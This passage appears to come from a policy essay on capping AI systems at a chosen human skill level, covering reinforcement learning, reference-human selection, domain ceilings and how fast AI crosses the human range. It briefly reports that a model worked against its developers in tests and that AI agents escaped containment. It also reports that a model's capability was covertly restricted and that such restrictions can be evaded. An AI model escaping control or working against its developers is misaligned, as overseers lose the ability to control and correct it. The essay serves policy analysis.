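But many of the published reversals may be statistical noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested nine public models under the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed both an early gain and a later loss, and that result was narrow and did not hold after correcting for the number of models tested. The length limit alone could create or hide the effect, because the original models write longer answers and reach the limit more often. In one comparison, the limit cut off 31 per cent of the original model's answers and 12 per cent of the trained model's.

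With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found real reversals in two models with 1.5 billion parameters, and no clear sign of one in two models with 7 billion. The losses came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems on which training had locked the model into one wrong answer. For example, before training, the model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average, training helped with hard problems.

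Other work found abilities that the original model hadn't shown. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), models learned to solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times in a row. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a standard method fell behind the original at 512 attempts, while a method that only discourages wrong answers stayed ahead by a growing margin. The result seems to depend on the method, the starting model, the task and the length of training.

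These experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, so they don't show how much of frontier models' ability comes from reinforcement learning. The dispute also matters less for a cap than it might seem, because sharpening alone can take a model past a cap on average performance. A model that raises its success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten has only been sharpened, but its users now get from one attempt what used to take a thousand attempts and a judge.

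A base model's bounds are also extremely wide, because language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one short enough to write down. Restricting a system to what is "within reach of the original model" therefore limits it only if someone also specifies how many attempts the original model gets.

### What an imitation-bounded system would have to give up

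A developer who wants imitation to hold a system at human level can keep the training stages that copy people, as long as people produced the examples. The developer must remove every stage that rewards results, because such a stage makes the ceiling depend on whatever scores the results.

| Training step | What sets the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Predicting human text, or fine-tuning on human examples | The demonstrators' own work |
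| Training on outputs that someone selected as the best | The demonstrators' best attempts, and more with each round |
| Reinforcement learning from people's preferences | What the raters can recognise as better |
| Reinforcement learning from tests, proofs or self-play | The difficulty of the tasks and the computing power available |

Most people can recognise a better melody than they could write, and the same is true of many arguments and computer programs. Rewarding a model for what raters prefer can therefore take it well beyond the raters' own ability, even though the reward depends on human judgement.

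Training on selected outputs is the easiest of these steps to overlook, because each round looks like ordinary imitation. Suppose a developer draws two outputs at a time, keeps the better one, trains the model to imitate the winners, and repeats. If the model copies the winners exactly, ten rounds give the same result as picking the best of 1,024 outputs from the original model, and twenty rounds the same as picking the best of about a million. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2 partly on outputs chosen this way. A rule that banned only "reinforcement learning" would permit this kind of training, so the rule should ban any training on a model's own outputs that depends on how good they are.

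Choosing among human examples is less of a problem, but it changes which humans set the ceiling. A model that learns only from the top-voted answers on a programming forum imitates programmers at their best. The developer could keep this step if they openly defined the cap by that standard.

The same limits have to apply after training. A user who can run the model a thousand times and has a program to check the answers can add selection in an afternoon, without changing the model. A developer could prevent this by keeping the model on its own servers, limiting repeated attempts at the same task and refusing to connect it to automatic judges. Nobody can enforce those limits once the model is publicly available to download.

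## Choosing a reference human for a given purpose

A hospital that wants software to book appointments needs a much less capable system than a laboratory that wants new antibiotics. Anyone choosing a reference human should therefore start with the job the system will do.

### A selection procedure

The designer first names the job by its finished product, such as "process the invoices of a 200-person firm" rather than "help with office work". The designer then identifies the least capable person or group that could do the job, and the least capable person or group that could cause the harm people fear. Finally, the designer checks whether any ceiling lies between the two.

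If *N* is the level of ability the job needs and *H* is the lowest level at which the harm becomes possible, the ceiling *C* has to satisfy

*N* ≤ *C* < *H*.

The cap should be close to *N*, because tests often miss some of what a system can do. If *N* is as high as *H*, a cap can't make the system both useful and safe, and protection has to come from something else.

A single scale is too simple for most serious harms, which need several skills at once. A cap can prevent such a harm by holding down just one of those skills, but a user may supply the missing one. Let *h(k)* be the skill the harm requires at task *k*, *c(k)* the system's cap and *u(k)* the user's own skill. The harm is possible if

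max(*c(k)*, *u(k)*) ≥ *h(k)* for every task *k*.

Suppose an attack needs a score of 80 in biology and 60 in laboratory work, and the cap allows the system 90 in biology and 20 in laboratory work. A novice who scores 30 in laboratory work couldn't carry out the attack even with the system's help, but a technician who scores 70 could. The same cap might therefore be safe for the general public and unsafe for a university's biology department, although the university can vet its staff.

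### Ordinary office work

An AI system that processes invoices needs no more ability than a typical worker, since a clerk can learn the job in a few months. The most likely harm is fraud, which an ordinary clerk can also commit, so no cap on ability would prevent it and still let the system do the job. Employers already manage this risk by having a second person approve large payments and by paying auditors, and both precautions also work on software. Engineering a pathogen or breaking into a power grid takes much rarer skills, so a cap could be set well below that level and still allow invoice processing. The designer would still have to limit the number of copies, because one dishonest clerk can telephone perhaps 50 pensioners a day, while 10,000 copies could telephone half a million.

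Building such a system is harder than choosing its ceiling. Models that have solved long-standing problems in mathematics still fall short at work that employers expect of ordinary staff. If a developer kept improving one of these models until it could reliably do a clerk's job, the model would also be superhuman at mathematics and probably very good at hacking. A single-person ceiling would rule out this model, since no ordinary employee could match it at everything. To comply, the developer might have to train a much narrower model.

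### Faster medical research

Which people are needed to speed up medical research depends on what is slowing it down. Testing a new drug in patients takes years, and ordinary experts can do much of the work involved, such as designing trials, finding suitable patients, analysing results and preparing applications for approval. A system at the level of a credentialed expert could do a lot of this, especially if many copies of it were running. For a disease that nobody understands well, such as Alzheimer's, progress may depend on a theory that only an exceptional scientist would think of.

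The ceiling is hard to test in either case. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from the evaluator METR, points out that no single number measures what most scientists do. Peers judge physicists, chemists and biologists on the quality of their work. An inspector could compare a system with biostatisticians on a set of trial data, but could not easily compare it with "a medical researcher".

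Whether a cap can be both useful and safe also varies within medicine. A cardiologist's knowledge of heart valves is of little use to a terrorist, so a system could safely have it. But a virologist's knowledge may be enough to start an epidemic as well as to develop a vaccine. A cap high enough for research on viruses may therefore be too high to be safe, and the laboratory would have to rely instead on restricting who can use the system and what it can order or make.

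### Solving alignment

*Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than any human. Researchers disagree widely about who could solve it, so they also disagree about whether a system capped at human level could.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, thinks a system at roughly his own level would be enough. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people alive today might never be able to align a superintelligence, but that aligning the next generation of models was much easier. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), his goal is a model "as good as us at alignment research" that people can trust to do the work. "Us" refers to specialists at a leading AI company, who are much more capable than the typical machine-learning engineer but not all as capable as John von Neumann.

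Leike argues that his colleagues could supervise such a system because they could read and understand its work, which is in their own field. He also reasons that if humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher at human level can too. The conclusion follows, but his opponents doubt that humans can work this out.

His evidence is that the automated researcher is arriving gradually. By January 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all the research code and reading most of the transcripts in which researchers look for bad behaviour. It had also passed the alignment team's interview on research ideas. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants. This suggests that they valued the assistants highly, but valued most of their staff more.

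The weak point is what Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks", where it is hard to tell whether an answer is good. His team spent much of 2025 on them and made little progress. He suggests several ways around the problem, such as letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. Other parts of the work can already be measured. For example, in research where a weak model supervises a stronger one, researchers calculate how much of the stronger model's ability the method brings out.

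Leike adds that his team spends very little of its time on decisions that need research taste. But the time spent on these decisions is a poor guide to their value. Researchers surveyed by Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that choosing better experiments would by itself make a company more than three times as fast.

Conjecture hoped to use systems of limited ability for a similar purpose. Once its cognitive emulations worked, they would speed up research on epistemology and on formal methods for aligning superintelligence, so that humanity could leave what the company called the "acute risk period" before anyone deployed an AGI. Conjecture wanted to build the limit on ability into the design, while Leike's automated researcher is at human level only because AI development passes through that level, which he warns may happen quickly. Conjecture accepted that its route would be slower and that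 careless or malicious users could still cause a disaster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the problem may need people more capable than anyone alive today, and he has favoured making humans more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligence. One way would be to scan a trusted person's brain and run it as software, so that the person could improve their own mind. Conjecture listed him among those who consider such uploads a comparatively safe route to AGI. A serious objection is that scientists would understand useful parts of the brain long before they could copy a whole one, and AI companies could use that knowledge to build more powerful systems that are not copies of a trusted person.

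If Yudkowsky is right, *N* is above every human ceiling, and no system capped at human level could finish the job. But his remark that "something might go right" with ten more people like Paul Christiano fits a milder view, that the best people are good enough but too few. On that view, a cap at the level of the best individual could work if the developer allowed several copies.

### Whether ordinary experts can do and check the work

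Much of this disagreement is about whether alignment can be divided into parts that ordinary experts can do and check. Measuring the mass of the Higgs boson could be divided this way, so thousands of trained physicists could do it together. A large group of expert-level systems should be enough if alignment is similar, but adding more experts may achieve little if it depends on one insight that only an Einstein would have.

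The work might also be too hard for ordinary experts to do but easy enough for them to check. Leike relies partly on this possibility, since he thinks judging an idea is usually easier than having it. For such work, the developer could build a system as capable as the best individual and have ordinary experts approve or reject its proposals.

In mathematics, people can verify a proof without understanding it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the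 next day. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

No such program can check an alignment proposal, because nobody has written down precisely what it would have to prove. Experts would have to understand the proposal, which takes far longer than running a proof checker. Even in mathematics, much of a result's value depends on people understanding it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to find many uses for the ideas in the 372 papers that OpenAI released in October, if and when they understand them.

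One reader of Leike's essay doubted that anyone could separate the fuzzy parts of the work and check them. A model that writes a large program makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting, and there are too many for people to check them all. Human scientists also catch one another's mistakes because they work independently and make different ones. If closely related models do most of the research, they may all miss the same mistake. This objection is stronger than the complaint that models lack taste, because it would still apply to models whose average judgement was as good as a person's.

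The practical record is mixed. Leike reports that, in Anthropic's tests from September 2025 onwards, fairly simple changes to training almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, in which a model works against its developers to reach a goal. This supports his view that ordinary experts can make progress. But he describes this work as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still understand what the models wrote. OpenAI's agents also escaped containment later in 2026.

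If experts can't check the work, raising the ceiling could make things worse, because a more capable system can produce a more convincing wrong answer. A sensible developer would start with systems at the level of an ordinary alignment researcher and give them the parts of the work that can be measured reliably. The developer would raise the ceiling only with evidence that people can recognise good work on the remaining parts.

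Alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same tasks as other machine-learning researchers, such as writing training code and running experiments. A system able to do their work could therefore also do harm by helping to build a more powerful and less controllable AI. Companies are already building more powerful systems with human staff, so *H* is probably no higher than *N*. A cap on skill can't allow alignment research while preventing this harm, so a regulator would have to control the computers on which such a system could run experiments.

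### When one expert is enough for a catastrophe

The harm a single expert can do depends more on the field than on how good the expert is. The world's best historian poses little danger. The FBI concluded that one US Army microbiologist, Bruce Ivins, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins was an experienced specialist with access to the right laboratory, but the attack didn't require one of the world's greatest scientists. A ceiling at the level of a credentialed expert is therefore safe for history but too high for some parts of microbiology.

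This suggests setting a separate ceiling for each domain. A system might be as good as the best living mathematician at mathematics, as good as an ordinary nurse at medicine, and no better than a layperson at making pathogens. It would be far more useful than a system held in every domain to the ceiling set for the most dangerous one.

Anthropic has already limited one of its models, Claude Fable 5, in this way. Company documentation quoted in METR's note describes measures that make the model less effective when users ask for help developing frontier language models, for example with training infrastructure or AI chip design. At first Claude's responses didn't disclose the restriction to users, but later they did. As with safety filters, the model may still have the skill, and anyone who gets around the restriction could then use it.

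A deeper problem for domain ceilings is that skills transfer from one domain to another. Gene therapies often use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, so a system that designs such therapies has to know how to change which cells a virus enters. Someone who finds a security flaw in order to fix it could use the same flaw to break in. A good general reasoner can also learn a forbidden subject from a textbook.

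People who are skilled in one field tend to be skilled in others, which gives a rough idea of how unusual some domain ceilings are. If skill in two fields is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, someone five standard deviations above average in the first is, on average, three above in the second. A system with that much skill in chemistry and none in poisons would be unlike any chemist, so its developer could not produce it just by imitating one and would have to remove the skill in poisons.

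AI systems, however, are more uneven than people, so domain ceilings are more likely to work for them. METR looked for changes in the pace of discovery in 2026, and the results varied widely by field. Projects reported far more security flaws. The count rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026 for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and from 6 to 39 by early August for the encryption library OpenSSL. Mathematics had probably sped up too. But METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which included making chess programs stronger and training small models faster. If skill transferred freely between technical fields, these results should have been more alike.

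Unfortunately, hacking is close to programming, which nearly every AI developer wants to improve. Anthropic reported that engineers with no security training had asked its model Mythos Preview to find serious software flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. In terms of the formula above, the model supplied nearly all the skill.

The damage from hacking has grown much more slowly than AI's skill at it. The security company VulnCheck counted 45 per cent more known flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more flaws that attackers had used. Defenders may be fixing many flaws before attackers can use them. Attacks can also come months or years after a flaw becomes known, so it is too early to conclude that expert-level hacking by AI is safe.

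A domain ceiling is most believable where the dangerous skill is very different from the useful one and needs facts that a developer can leave out of the training data. It is least believable for hacking by a system that has to write good software.

### How long AI takes to cross the human range

A model keeps improving until its development ends. If it goes from "expert" to "best ever" within a few months, the developer has little time to notice and stop.

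AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to forecast AI, has measured how long computers took to cross the range of human skill in several tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing in chess at about 49 years, from a program with a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957 to the first program rated above any human's record, at 2902, in 2006. If progress had been steady, programs would have taken about 16 of those years to go from professional level (about 2200) to the human record (2882). Progress did not slow when programs reached the top of the human range, and by 2020 the best program was rated 3558.

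Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to champion. They spent most of that time at amateur levels. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and the top-ranked player in the world in May 2017, so it took only 19 months to get from the level of a good professional to that of the best.

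In English draughts, the champion Marion Tinsley was far better than his closest rival, so the level of a cap set at "the best player" would have depended on whether he counted. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates AI's crossing of the human range from about 1956 to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer.

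AI took about two decades to go from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft, a strategy video game. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, adds that the comparison with human players depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

The time programs took to cross the human range differs even more between two tasks outside games. Programs that sort photographs into categories went from an untrained person's level to a trained person's in three years, from 2012 to 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Progress was much slower in detecting diabetic eye disease. The first program, in 1996, caught 88 per cent of cases, more than the average specialist's 82 per cent, but it raised a false alarm for about one healthy eye in six, compared with one in twenty for specialists.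 A program matched specialists on both measures in 2016. Johnson gives the time as about ten years in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, but the dates are 20 years apart.

| Task | Part of the human range | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best ever | 1957–2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to about champion level | about 1956–1994 | 38 years |
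| Go | Beginner to best living player | before 1987–2017 | over 30 years |
| Go | Good professional to best living player | 2015–2017 | 19 months |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | 1998–2018 | about 20 years |
| Diabetic eye disease | Just below specialist to specialist | 1996–2016 | 20 years |
| Sorting photographs | Untrained to trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 years |
| Mathematics | Best school students to beyond any mathematician | July 2025–November 2026 | 16 months |

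The last row is the most worrying for anyone who plans to stop in time. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for teenagers whose problems have known answers. Williams recounts that a language model settled a fairly famous open problem for the first time in May 2026, and that the Riemann hypothesis was settled exactly six months later. If the May result marks the level of a good professional, AI went from that level to beyond the best mathematicians in half a year.

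Almost nobody predicted this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. A regulator who relied on expert forecasts to decide when to start testing would have started too late.

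An AI system can be beyond any mathematician and still leave many problems unsolved. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372, or 9 per cent. Each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. No human could produce 372 such results, but human mathematicians might still solve some of the other 91 per cent before the model does.

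AI is improving more slowly at other kinds of work. Reinforcement learning drove much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is vague or takes years to confirm. On these tasks, AI may take much longer to go from the level of an expert to that of the best human ever, and on many of them that progress hasn't begun.

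Some forecasters expect that to change soon. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They describe this as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best humans without AI. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds that it would come before 2029. The new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

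Faster progress leaves less time to stop. A step from expert to best ever that would take a year at the old speed takes six months at double the speed, and a thorough comparison with human experts might take three of those months. A developer should test after each fixed increase in training rather than on fixed dates, and should leave a wide margin. Aiming for a system between the 99th percentile and the best who ever lived would be reckless in any field moving as fast as mathematics.

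### The four references compared

The table assumes one copy working at human speed unless it says otherwise.

| Reference human | What it permits | Can an inspector test it? | How a system gets past it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical worker | Routine work under normal supervision | Yes, with a few dozen recruits for each job | Many fast copies, or one hidden strength such as hacking | Office work |
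| Credentialed expert | The work of a specialist, including dangerous specialists | Yes for the median expert, but the top 1 per cent takes hundreds of recruits | Making fewer slips than its demonstrators, or combining many fields | Most medical research, and the measurable parts of alignment |
| Best individual | New theories, and perhaps new weapons | Only where contests or open problems exist | Search, selection and reinforcement learning | Problems that don't divide but that other people can check, under tight security |
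| Team or institution | Anything an organisation has done, including building nuclear weapons | Only by comparing whole projects, at great expense | More agents, longer hours or better communication | Large projects with fixed limits on agents, hours and equipment |
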